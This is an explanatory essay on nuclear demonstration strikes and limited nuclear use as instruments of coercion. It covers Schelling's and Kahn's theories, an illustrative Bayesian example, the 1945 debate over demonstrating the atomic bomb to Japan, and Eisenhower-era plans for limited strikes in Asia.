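# Demonstration strikes and limited nuclear use as instruments of coercion

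## What a demonstration strike is and how it is meant to coerce

A demonstration strike is a nuclear explosion that a government sets off to show its will or capability, in a place where the blast does little or no military damage, such as open sea, desert or the upper atmosphere. It is one form of limited nuclear use, in which a state fires one or a few nuclear weapons and keeps back most of its arsenal. Officials and strategists have argued about both since 1945, chiefly as ways to stop a war that is going badly, or to make an opponent drop a demand, without starting a nuclear exchange that would ruin both sides. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so the argument rests on plans, past crises, experiments, simulations, and theory that dates mostly from the 1950s and 1960s.

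That theory centres on coercion, which means getting an opponent to choose what one wants by threatening or inflicting harm that one can stop or continue. Deterrence is coercion that keeps an opponent from acting, while compellence makes it act, stop or give something up. Pauly and McDermott, political scientists at Brown University, note in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that scholars widely regard compellence as the harder of the two. Using a nuclear weapon in the middle of a war is mostly compellent, because the target (the government that has to decide how to respond) is already doing what the sender wants stopped.

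Resolve is the willingness to accept losses and risk rather than give way. Escalation is any increase in the violence or scope of a conflict, intended or not. First use means using nuclear weapons in a conflict before the opponent has used any. A non-strategic, or tactical, nuclear weapon is meant for battlefield or regional targets. It usually has a shorter range, and often a lower yield (explosive power), than the missiles that nuclear powers aim at each other's homelands.

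### From words to cities

In *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) sorts the milder ways of raising nuclear fear into words and deeds. Among words, an allusion reminds others that one has nuclear weapons and that they do terrible damage, without making a specific or imminent threat. An example is Donald Trump's January 2018 tweet that his nuclear button was bigger than Kim Jong Un's. An expressed threat includes a demand and is backed by some physical step. Among deeds, a gesture is a change in the posture of nuclear forces that the sender wants others to notice, and preparation is actually readying weapons for use.

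Alerts can be either. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the United States moved its forces worldwide from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3, one step up its scale of readiness. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, said in 1985 that Washington had wanted Soviet intelligence to detect the change, and that "we were far from a decision to go to nuclear war".

The next step above an alert is a nuclear test, a real explosion on a test range and outside any war. A demonstration strike follows, over empty land or sea during a crisis or war. The next step is a strike on an isolated military target, such as a ship far from port or a remote radar station, which kills a small number of people. Battlefield use comes after that, probably with several weapons, against troops, airfields or bridges. The final step is a strike on a city.

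This order is approximate. An alert kills nobody, but the target may think a launch is coming. Governments raise alert levels to prepare to fire, to impress an opponent or to protect their forces from a first strike, and these purposes are hard to tell apart from outside. A nuclear test is physically far more violent than an alert but may well cause less alarm.

### Changing the battle and changing a mind

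A nuclear strike can change the battle by destroying what the opponent needs in order to fight. It can also change the opponent's mind by making its leaders afraid of what comes next. Planners often want both effects from the same weapon, and a strike on an airfield may well achieve them. But the two aims require different designs. To change the battle, the attacker wants surprise, enough weapons to do the job and no pause in which the enemy can disperse. A strike meant to change the opponent's mind has to be noticed and accompanied by a message, and the attacker must then stop for long enough to get an answer. The choice of target can also differ. Destroying the enemy's headquarters, for example, is very useful in the battle but removes the people who would have to decide to give in.

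Secrecy is one of the better clues to which aim matters most. Perkovich proposes five questions about any physical move with nuclear forces: whether it is secret, whether it is very hard to detect, whether it is rare, whether it involves the weapons themselves, and whether it is more consistent with an attack than with protecting one's own forces. The more of these questions are answered yes, the more serious the move. A government that intends to fire will probably hide its preparations, so missiles moved in plain view are more likely to be for show.

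The same explosion can also affect people and their government differently. German bombs on London in 1940 were pure terror for the people in the streets. For Winston Churchill's government, they reduced efficiency by delaying trains and frightening workers, but a few casualties were not going to coerce it. A small nuclear strike on troops at the front could fail in the same way if the soldiers broke but the cabinet commanding them saw only a military loss.

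### The harm held back

The London example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). That book and his earlier *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) set out the standard account of how nuclear coercion might work. Schelling begins by distinguishing between taking something and making someone hand it over. An army can storm a town against the defenders' wishes if it is stronger than they are. To get them to open the gates, it has to give them a reason, and its ability to hurt them is one. Schelling writes that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". His simplest example is the "come-along" hold in unarmed combat. Blows can disable a man, but making him walk to jail requires causing him pain that eases as long as he keeps walking.

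A victim gives way when it expects more pain and believes that yielding will prevent it. Pain already inflicted is not enough by itself. Brute force therefore succeeds when it is used, while the power to hurt succeeds best when it is held in reserve. A demonstration strike does not fit neatly into either category, but Schelling accepts it with some regret because the power to hurt often needs "some performance of it" before anyone takes it seriously. Since the weapon used in the strike is spent, its value to the sender lies in what the target now thinks about the sender's unused weapons.

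Schelling reads the bombs of August 1945 in this way. Destroying two industrial cities gained the United States little in a military sense, and the political target at Hiroshima was "the survivors in Tokyo". (Whether American officials saw it like that is a question for historians, and the theory does not depend on the answer.)

On this account, coercion has some requirements. The victim must be able to avoid the harm, because the prospect of certain death may stun him but leaves him no choice. The two sides' interests cannot be completely opposed, or each would simply keep hurting the other. The threat must also be directed at someone who can understand it and respond. A driver who edges into a junction threatens to damage both cars, and hopes that the other driver values his car, sees the danger and has control of the wheel. Schelling remarks that the threat will not work against an unmanned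 vehicle.

In the world wars, an army usually had to win before it could do as it liked to the enemy's population. A nuclear state can do so within hours, without winning first. Restraint therefore cannot wait for one side's defeat and has to happen during the war. Limited nuclear use is an attempt, possibly a hopeless one, to combine such restraint with violence.

### A risk that neither side controls

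This account has a weakness when both sides have arsenals that would survive an attack. Starting an all-out war would then be suicidal, so the target has little reason to believe a threat to do it. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance", which Allison (2025), in *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine*, still treats as the core of nuclear deterrence. A government that cannot credibly threaten to start the war on purpose can still raise the risk that it starts through an accident, a misjudgement or the act of a third party, and can keep doing so until the other side backs down.

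Schelling imagines two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can step nearer the edge or dance on the loose gravel, and the one who cares less about the quarrel should be the first to call it off. This contest is usually called brinkmanship. Pauly and McDermott illustrate it with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. John F. Kennedy's naval quarantine of the island raised the chance of shooting. At about the same time, one American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Nikita Khrushchev proved less willing than Kennedy to let the danger continue.

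On this view, a demonstration strike coerces by sharply raising the risk of nuclear war. Its military effect hardly matters, and the outcome depends more on nerve than on numbers of warheads. Schelling argued along these lines about Berlin in a 1961 paper. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig disagrees, arguing that a state with the superior arsenal will run more risk because it can hope to destroy much of the other side's force before that force is used. Pauly and McDermott answer that such an attack may not work well enough, and that the other side may act first if it sees the threat. Perkovich suggests a different amendment. He argues that leaders manipulate fear of nuclear war, which need not match the probability of war multiplied by its consequences. If so, small steps could frighten an adversary far more than their actual danger warrants.

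### The staircase and the escalator

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn thought that annihilation was unlikely to come by accident and that nations might instead reach it through a series of deliberate choices. He drew the stages as a ladder of 44 rungs in seven groups, separated by six thresholds. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the ladder runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons among the rungs. Kahn offered the ladder as an aid to thought and warned against treating it as a template for every crisis, a caution that Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) repeats.

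Demonstrations appear on widely separated rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder. In Georgetown Security Studies Review's listing, a "spectacular show of force" is rung 18, below the "No nuclear use" threshold. An "exemplary" local nuclear war is rung 21, just above that threshold. A "demonstration attack" is rung 26, above a further threshold beyond which the homelands of the great powers are attacked. People who argue about whether "a demonstration" would be safe may have different rungs in mind. "Barely nuclear war" is only rung 15, below the "No nuclear use" threshold, which suggests that Kahn thought a marginal use of nuclear weapons might not end the wider restraint on using them.

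Pauly and McDermott, adapting a remark by Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, describe two schools: one sees escalation as a staircase that leaders choose to climb, and the other as an escalator that carries them up. Neither picture quite explains why brinkmanship should work. If leaders are rational and stay in control, they will stop short of the top, and everyone knows it. The political theorist Robert Powell made this objection to Schelling in 1985. If all-out war is irrational, limited strikes will stay limited and leave nothing to chance, unless one assumes an accident or a fit of madness. If events carry leaders along instead, a person must still decide how to respond to an accident before it leads to nuclear war, barring a doomsday machine.

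Their own answer is that chance and choice coexist, because the leader who decides has emotions. They name three sources of risk: accidents, to which a leader may overreact; weak self-control under humiliation or provocation; and the acts of others whom the leader cannot control and may misread. No government can be sure how the other side's leader will behave when angry, frightened or facing a loss, and this uncertainty can make a threat credible even when carrying it out would be irrational. They also expect escalation to change little for a while and then sharply at tipping points, instead of climbing rung by rung as Kahn described.

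Anger can make a sender's threat believable, but it can also make the target of a demonstration strike hit back when it ought to yield. Schelling wrote that revenge is among the few satisfactions war offers, and that a country whose city is bombed usually bombs back if it can, but he gave revenge little place in his theory.

The emotional account is a theory that has not been tested on its own, and how much it explains is unsettled. In a roundtable that Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) published under the article's title, Joshua Rovner suggested that threats of this kind may produce neither the leverage nor the escalation that scholars expect. Pauly and McDermott replied that the net effect is still unclear. The roundtable's introduction also recalls an older objection to the escalator. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that the idea of a war nobody chose rests to an extraordinary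 degree on the crisis of July 1914, and that German leaders had given up control in that crisis rather than lost it. Other scholars contest his reading.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, and describe no real crisis. A target believes with probability 0.3 that the sender is resolved. Resolved senders carry out a demonstration strike with probability 0.5. Irresolute ones do so with probability 0.1, because the strike is costly and dangerous for someone who does not mean to go on. The sender strikes. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, the target's belief becomes

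(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.68.

Suppose the target loses 20 if it yields. If it resists, it has a 0.5 chance of losing 100 against a resolved sender and loses nothing against an irresolute one. Before the strike, the target puts the chance that the sender is resolved at 0.3, so its expected loss from resisting is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, and it does better to resist. The strike makes the target think the sender is more likely to be resolved, which raises the expected loss to about 34, so the target should yield. In Schelling's terms, the target will tolerate up to a 20 per cent risk of disaster rather than yield, and the strike raises its estimate of that risk from 15 to about 34 per cent.

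Now suppose the strike also increases the loss from yielding by 15, because the public is furious, allies are watching, and a government that gives way to one nuclear explosion may expect to face another. The loss from yielding is then 35, which makes resisting the slightly better choice again.

| | Before the strike | After the strike | After it, if yielding costs 15 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the sender is resolved | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
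| Expected loss from resisting | 15 | 34 | 34 |
| Cost of yielding | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Better choice | Resist | Yield | Resist |

The table summarizes the central dispute about demonstration strikes. Those who expect them to work focus on the first two rows, and those who expect defiance focus on the third. The target learns the same thing from the explosion in either case. Psychologists call part of the target's added resistance to coercion reactance, the urge to defend a freedom of choice that someone is trying to take away. Pauly and McDermott cite work by Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman that uses reactance to explain why threats fail. Surveys and war games give indirect evidence of how strong the added resistance would be after a real nuclear explosion.

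The result also depends on how often irresolute senders bluff. If they struck with a probability above about 0.32 instead of 0.1, the target's belief that the sender is resolved would stay below 0.4 after a strike, and it should resist even at the original value of 20. A strike is persuasive only to the extent that a bluffing sender would be unlikely to carry it out. Once the target knows how often resolved senders strike, seeing no strike lowers its belief from 0.3 to about 0.19, so a government that has let it be known that it might fire a warning shot loses some credibility if it holds back.

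### Four conditions for success

A demonstration strike can coerce only if four things hold together.

1. The target understands the message. It has to know who fired (specialists call this attribution), what the sender wants and, as Schelling adds, perhaps what the sender does not want. Signals go astray more often than their senders expect. In 1969 Richard Nixon and Kissinger put American nuclear forces on alert so that Moscow would press North Vietnam for concessions, and according to Perkovich neither government seemed affected. In the India-Pakistan crisis of 1986–87 a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme gave an Indian journalist a warning for Delhi, and the journalist spent several weeks looking for a better price for the interview.

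2. The target believes the sender, which means believing that it has more weapons and would use them. After border clashes with China in 1969, a Soviet writer with links to the KGB announced in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear installations stood aimed at Chinese nuclear facilities. He closed by saying that Moscow showed no noticeable preparations for war, which rather spoiled the effect.

3. The target believes that compliance will stop the harm. This is assurance, the promise that every coercive threat needs, and it is hard to give just after a nuclear explosion. In the same crisis of 1969 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport to begin negotiations, and some Chinese leaders feared that the offer was a smokescreen for a surprise invasion. In the worked example, a target that expects to face the same risk after yielding would pay 20 and still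 carry an expected loss of 34. No degree of belief in the sender's resolve could then make yielding worthwhile.

4. Yielding costs the target less than resisting. The sender has some power over this, since it chooses the demand. A call to halt an advance where it stands asks less than a call to surrender a province, and a target can present a ceasefire to its own public as something other than defeat. A state that is losing badly enough to consider a nuclear shot, however, may need more from the target than a halt.

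## 1945: the proposals to demonstrate the bomb and why they were refused

The first proposals for a nuclear demonstration came from scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In the last weeks before the bomb was ready, some of them suggested showing it to Japan, or to the world, before dropping it on a city. The officials and scientists advising the president discussed the idea between 31 May and 21 June 1945 and turned it down.

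### A lunch in Washington

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had formed the Interim Committee in early May, with Harry Truman's approval, to recommend how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy after the war. Its members included James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, and Ralph Bard, under secretary of the navy. Four physicists advised it as a Scientific Panel: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton.

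Planning for a strike was well advanced by then. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) records that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had told Truman in April that the target was, and always had been, Japan. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a separate Target Committee was choosing cities partly for the psychological effect of bombing them. The committee also wanted the first use to be spectacular enough for the whole world to grasp the weapon's importance.

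On 31 May Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999), an official history, places the discussion over lunch. The Committee's notes cover only the sessions before and after lunch (10:00 to 1:15 and 2:15 to 4:15), so accounts of the exchange probably rest on memory. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* lists the objections that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners of war into the area, and that the new weapon might lose its power to shock.

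The Committee preferred to strike without warning. It agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant that employed many workers and had their houses close around it. Burr notes that the historian Barton Bernstein reads this choice as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing.

### The Franck Report

On 2 June Compton told scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which he directed, what the Committee had concluded. By 11 June a group under the physicist James Franck had written a dissent. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed a demonstration. The group's main aim was to preserve the chance of controlling nuclear weapons after the war, rather than to frighten Japan.

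The Franck Report argued that the American monopoly could not last, because other countries knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union would almost certainly find uranium in its territory. Having more bombs than a rival would not make the United States safe, because an enemy could strike first and American industry and population were crowded into a few large cities. The country could protect itself only through an international agreement with real inspection or by dispersing its cities.

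Franck and colleagues thought that other governments wanted an agreement as much as the United States did and that only mistrust stood in the way, so how Washington first revealed the bomb mattered a great deal. If the United States built the bomb secretly and suddenly used it on Japan, few would believe that it wanted to abolish such weapons. (Army censors later inked over a sentence in which the committee feared that other nations would see the United States as a nascent Germany.) The committee proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, then the wartime alliance against the Axis. The United States could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use."

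The United States might still use the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, but only if the allies and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or at least to evacuate a named region. The committee doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, since ordinary air raids would already have burned most of Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe.

The plan was meant to assure more than to compel. Its main audience was the future parties to a treaty, and an offer rather than a demand was to follow the explosion, which made it very different from a warning shot. The two halves of the plan are also hard to reconcile, because a government that had won trust by not using the bomb would have lost much of that trust by using it a few weeks later.

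Franck and colleagues also argued that if international control was unlikely, even a demonstration would be a mistake. The arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after it, and rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The United States was about to learn how to make explosive from common uranium and thorium, which would give it a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, it would do better to keep rivals uncertain. The committee recognized three possible reasons not to wait: the secret might leak, the public might refuse to fund the work without seeing a result, and prolonged secrecy might itself breed distrust.

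### The Panel changes the question

Franck carried the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide told him, untruthfully, that Stimson was out of town. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) also describes Compton's covering note, in which he complained that the scientists had ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He added that they had ignored the danger that, if the bomb were not used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. The museum is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, but his assistant George Harrison summarized its arguments for him in a memorandum of 26 June.

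The Scientific Panel answered on 16 June in a report of about a page, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The Panel said that some of their colleagues wanted a "purely technical demonstration", an explosion that hit nothing, because they hoped to outlaw the weapon, while others wanted immediate military use to save American lives. The Panel sided with the second group, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

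Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, point out that the Panel had a different audience in mind from the Franck committee. The committee had asked how to reveal the bomb to the allies without wrecking the chance of arms control, whereas the Panel asked what would make Japan surrender, and a desert explosion before foreign diplomats was unlikely to meet that test. The Panel did consider the postwar argument to some extent. It recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, about the bomb beforehand, and it leaned towards the view that military use would improve international prospects. But it gave little reason for that view beyond saying that those who held it cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon.

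The Panel also made no "claim to special competence" in political, social or military problems, and whether an explosion would persuade the Japanese cabinet to surrender was one of these. Its four members did have authority on the physics, but they did not say which kinds of demonstration they had considered.

On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its earlier advice that the United States should use the bomb at the earliest opportunity, without warning, and on a "dual target" of a military installation or war plant next to homes or other easily damaged buildings (wording reproduced in Ptak 2008). The Committee did accept part of the Panel's advice on allies, and recommended that Truman tell Joseph Stalin about the weapon at their coming conference at Potsdam.

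### A warning, a poll and a petition

Bard had sat through these discussions, and on 27 June he wrote a dissent. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, Bard (1945) proposed warning Japan two or three days before the attack, rather than staging a demonstration. American emissaries might also meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast, explain the Soviet position, give them some information about the bomb, and pass on any assurances Truman wished to give about the emperor and the treatment of Japan after surrender. The proposal addressed what Japan could expect if it gave in, which neither the Franck committee nor the Panel had taken up. Its weakness was that Tokyo might dismiss a verbal warning as propaganda. Bard thought nobody in the country could judge its chances of success, and wrote that "the only way to find out is to try it out."

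In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, then director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes, from roughly two thirds of the academic staff outside two divisions he excluded. He dated the poll Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. Ptak puts the poll before the first nuclear test, which took place on 16 July, so Thursday 12 July would fit.

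| Option | Votes | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in the way most effective militarily in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46 |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26 |
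| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11 |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2 |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the least clear. It could mean an explosion over empty Japanese land, an attack on a naval base, or the destruction of one city before others. The third reading is plausible. In his covering note on the Franck Report, Compton had used "military demonstration" for an actual attack, and Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* uses the phrase the same way when it summarizes the Panel's advice. The question didn't clarify the phrase, since it referred only to "any new weapons that may develop", as FPIF's *If They'd Listened to the Scientists* shows.

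The result depends on which reading the voters had in mind. If the 46 per cent wanted a harmless explosion, then 83 per cent wanted some such demonstration before, or instead of, full use. If they meant an attack on a real target, 61 per cent were content for the first bomb to hit Japan, and only 37 per cent clearly asked for a harmless display. Gizmodo's *Take the Same Ethics Poll* repeats a third count, which adds up the first three options to get 87 per cent in favour of some military use. The sum is correct, but it groups people who wanted to invite Japanese observers to America with people who wanted no delay at all. Only about one in seven of these scientists chose the option closest to what the Interim Committee had already recommended.

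Leo Szilard, a member of the Franck committee, made a last attempt with a petition to Truman dated 17 July. The signatories argued that atomic attacks could not be justified at least until the United States had published detailed surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. They did not call for a demonstration either. Burr counts about 68 signatories, while the museum counts 69 in Chicago and another 67 at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. According to WGBH, Groves had the petition classified and kept it from the president.

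### How good were the objections?

Nobody had tested a bomb when the Committee met on 31 May, so the fear of a dud was reasonable. A failure in front of an invited audience might have stiffened Japanese resistance, while a dud dropped on a Japanese city without warning would have caused no public embarrassment. The test in New Mexico on 16 July, 25 days after the Committee had settled the matter, considerably weakened the objection for the plutonium bomb. The uranium bomb had a different, simpler design and had never been fired, though its builders were confident in it.

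The risks that Japan would intercept the bomber or move prisoners to the site arose only if the United States announced a time and place in Japan. They did not apply to the Franck proposal, to the poll's option of an explosion in America, or to an unannounced burst near Tokyo. The men at lunch presumably had an announced demonstration in Japan in mind.

The more serious doubt is whether a demonstration would have impressed its audience. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider two possible sites. Tokyo Bay is about 15 kilometres across, so a night burst over the middle need not have damaged anything on land. But the light would have faded within seconds, few officials would have seen it, and the burst would have left no lasting evidence. A forested mountainside within 50 kilometres of the capital would have been better, because the flash would have been visible from Tokyo and a circle of burned and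 flattened trees three kilometres wide would have remained for inspection.

Japan's response to Hiroshima can be used to argue either that a demonstration would have worked or that it would have failed. Army leaders received accurate reports of the damage, yet reportedly told the cabinet that the bomb could have been a conventional one. They could surely have played down the destruction of a forest too. But Hiroshima is some 700 kilometres from Tokyo, and ministers might have found it harder to dismiss an explosion they had seen themselves. Von Hippel and Yoshida say that destroying the forest would "possibly" have had as much effect as destroying the two cities. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*, suspects that a harmless explosion would have failed. Nobody can settle this from the record.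 Historians still dispute how much the bombs, as against the Soviet declaration of war, contributed to Japan's surrender, and the effect of a demonstration is even harder to estimate.

The official histories do not list a shortage of bombs among the objections for 31 May, though it often comes up in later argument. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein) reproduces a telegram that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July. It forecast one plutonium bomb at the Pacific base about 6 August, a second about 24 August, possibly three in September and, with luck, seven or more in December. The uranium bomb brought the total for early August to two. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki attack, Groves (1945) reported that the next bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August, because the factories had gained four days on the schedule.

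A demonstration in early August would therefore have left one bomb to drop at once and another within about two weeks, well before the planned invasion of Kyushu on 1 November. The price would have been time rather than the ability to attack, although many people were dying in Asia every week. A demonstration in New Mexico need not have cost an extra bomb at all. The project exploded one there on 16 July anyway, without foreign guests. (It did invite them to the Bikini tests of 1946, by which time the bomb needed no introduction.)

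The objection most relevant to the theory of coercion is that a demonstration would have reduced the shock of the bomb. The planners of 1945 wanted surprise for its psychological effect on the Japanese, rather than for its usual purpose of winning battles. The objection is reasonable, since leaders may panic at something they have never imagined and adjust to something they have been shown. But the plan allowed a shocked government little time to reply. The strike order, *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (Office of the Chief of Staff, 1945), provided for further bombs "as soon as made ready", and the second fell three days after the first. On 10 August General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote on Groves's memorandum that no more were to be dropped on Japan without the president's express authority. Wellerstein thinks it unclear whether Truman had understood that the first two would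 come so close together.

### The decision as people remembered it

The participants' later accounts are more dramatic and less reliable than their papers. The physicist Karl Darrow wrote on 9 August 1945 that his friend Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and argued about it with the others for about an hour. Lawrence replied eight days later, after Japan had announced its surrender, that the discussion had taken perhaps ten minutes. He recalled that Oppenheimer had argued most strongly that only the destruction of a city would convince anyone.

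John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, recalled proposing at the White House on 18 June that Washington offer to let Japan keep its emperor and, if that failed, reveal the bomb. He said that Byrnes had blocked the idea. Burr also gives another account, in which McCloy raised the subject by asking why they should not use the bomb. The surviving minutes contain only hints of the exchange. Truman wrote in a later note, now in the Truman Library, that he himself had suggested giving Japan a chance to surrender after the test. The Potsdam Declaration of 26 July called on Japan to surrender but did not mention an atomic bomb. There is some evidence that Bard put his case to Truman in person, but Bard later denied it, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

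Groves (1963) told a television interviewer that a demonstration would have given up the element of surprise, which he thought was one reason Japan surrendered so quickly. He added that advocates of a demonstration did not seem to care as much as he did about the lives of American soldiers. Wellerstein finds Groves's recollections self-justifying and advises heavy scepticism about them. The Franck committee did weigh American lives, including both those at risk in 1945 and those that a future nuclear war might take.

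The papers of the time show that the burden of proof lay with the advocates of a demonstration. The Panel asked them to show that it would probably end the war, but neither the Panel nor the Committee asked for the same proof about the first bomb on a city. Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would and should use the bomb, and another historian, Robert Norris, calls his decision one "not to override previous plans". Others, including Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, think that he made a real choice. According to the museum, nobody ever presented the option of a demonstration to Truman.

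## 1953 to 1958: American plans for limited nuclear strikes in Asia

Between 1953 and 1958 Dwight Eisenhower's administration considered using small numbers of nuclear weapons in Asia, once in Indochina and twice against China. Its planners chose troops and airfields as targets, rather than the empty ground the Franck committee had favored, because they wanted to rescue a garrison or hold an island. They also hoped that fear of further strikes would make the enemy give up, but this was secondary. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, so any plan had to allow for nuclear retaliation.

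### Nuclear weapons as ordinary munitions

On 29 October 1953 the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence policy, adopted the paper NSC 162/2. Under paragraph 39b, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions" in any hostilities.

Money was a large part of the reason. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 168th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records the treasury secretary, George Humphrey, pressing for a radically different strategy, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) objecting that they could not concentrate on one striking force while their commitments stayed the same. Eisenhower sided with those who wanted to emphasize nuclear retaliation, saying that deterring a war mattered even more than winning one.

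The State and Defense Departments soon disagreed about what paragraph 39b meant. Walter Bedell Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, told Eisenhower that the paragraph let the armed forces plan on having nuclear weapons but did not settle whether they would use them. In a limited war, the president would have to ask whether nuclear use would widen the fighting, lose the support of allies or make the enemy more likely to use its own weapons strategically. Smith conceded that Washington might identify some tactical uses in advance.

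Under the 1956 policy, too, the armed forces could plan around nuclear weapons that the president might refuse to release. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, as reproduced by Wellerstein (2020), provides for nuclear use in general war, and in smaller operations "as authorized by the President". In the same years, NATO's planners were coming to depend on battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe.

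### The Korean precedent

Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, believed they had already seen nuclear coercion work. In May 1953, during the Korean armistice talks, the National Security Council agreed in principle on a plan to widen the war and use nuclear weapons if conditions required it. Dulles then told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that if the talks failed the United States would probably fight harder and might extend the area of conflict. He expected Nehru to pass this on to Beijing. The two sides signed an armistice on 27 July, and both Eisenhower and Dulles later gave the nuclear threat much of the credit.

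The timing makes it doubtful that American nuclear hints ended the Korean War. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and within two weeks his successors had decided to end the war. On 30 March the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, made a concession on the main obstacle, the fate of prisoners who did not want to go home. Dulles did not speak to Nehru until about seven weeks later. His own record of the conversation does not mention nuclear weapons, and Nehru denied passing on any threat. The hints may have hurried the final bargaining, but they could not have caused Zhou's earlier concession.

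### Dien Bien Phu, 1954

In March 1954 the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement fighting French rule in Vietnam, surrounded more than 10,000 French-led troops in the valley of Dien Bien Phu. General Paul Ély, the French chief of staff, went to Washington to ask for help. He and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, discussed what became Operation Vulture. At least about 60 B-29 bombers from the Philippines, with fighters from American carriers, would bomb the besiegers. The main plan used conventional bombs.

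In early April 1954, a Pentagon study group concluded that three tactical nuclear weapons, properly used, would be enough to destroy the Viet Minh effort around Dien Bien Phu. Radford's aide took the finding to the State Department on 7 April and asked whether Dulles might seek French agreement in advance. Douglas MacArthur II, the department's counselor, objected that an approach to the French would leak and cause an outcry in allied parliaments. The proposed strike was meant to rescue the trapped French garrison. In 2022, American officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon to rescue its own trapped forces at Kherson.

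Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, opposed intervention altogether. His staff estimated that winning in Indochina after a French withdrawal would take seven American divisions, or twelve if China came in, and that nuclear weapons would not reduce the number. Only a year after the Korean War, planners most feared that China would respond by intervening. The ground was also unsuitable for nuclear strikes, because the Viet Minh had dug trenches so close to the French lines that bombs hitting the attackers would endanger the garrison, and jungle hid much of the Viet Minh supply system.

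On 30 April Eisenhower and Vice-President Richard Nixon discussed the matter with Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant. They doubted that atomic bombs would be effective around Dien Bien Phu, but considered telling the French they could have a few. The French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, said that Dulles had already offered him two in Paris earlier that month. Bidault said he refused because the bombs would have killed the garrison along with its attackers.

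Dulles denied making any offer. His statement to NATO ministers on 23 April that the alliance should treat nuclear weapons as conventional may have caused the confusion. Historians have not found an American record of an offer, and Bidault was under great strain at the time, so a misunderstanding seems more likely. But the conversation of 30 April shows that the White House did not find the idea too outlandish to discuss.

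Eisenhower never had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons to relieve the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. On 3 April 1954 congressional leaders made their support for any intervention depend on allies joining in, and Britain declined later that month. The garrison fell on 7 May.

### The first Taiwan Strait crisis, 1954–55

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists had lost the Chinese mainland to the Communists in 1949 but still held Taiwan and several small islands close to the mainland coast, including Quemoy and Matsu. On 3 September 1954 Communist artillery began shelling Quemoy. The Joint Chiefs were already divided about the islands. A memorandum in the State Department files records that Radford sided with the air force and navy chiefs, who wanted American forces to defend the islands, against Ridgway, the army chief, who thought that Taiwan could do without the islands.

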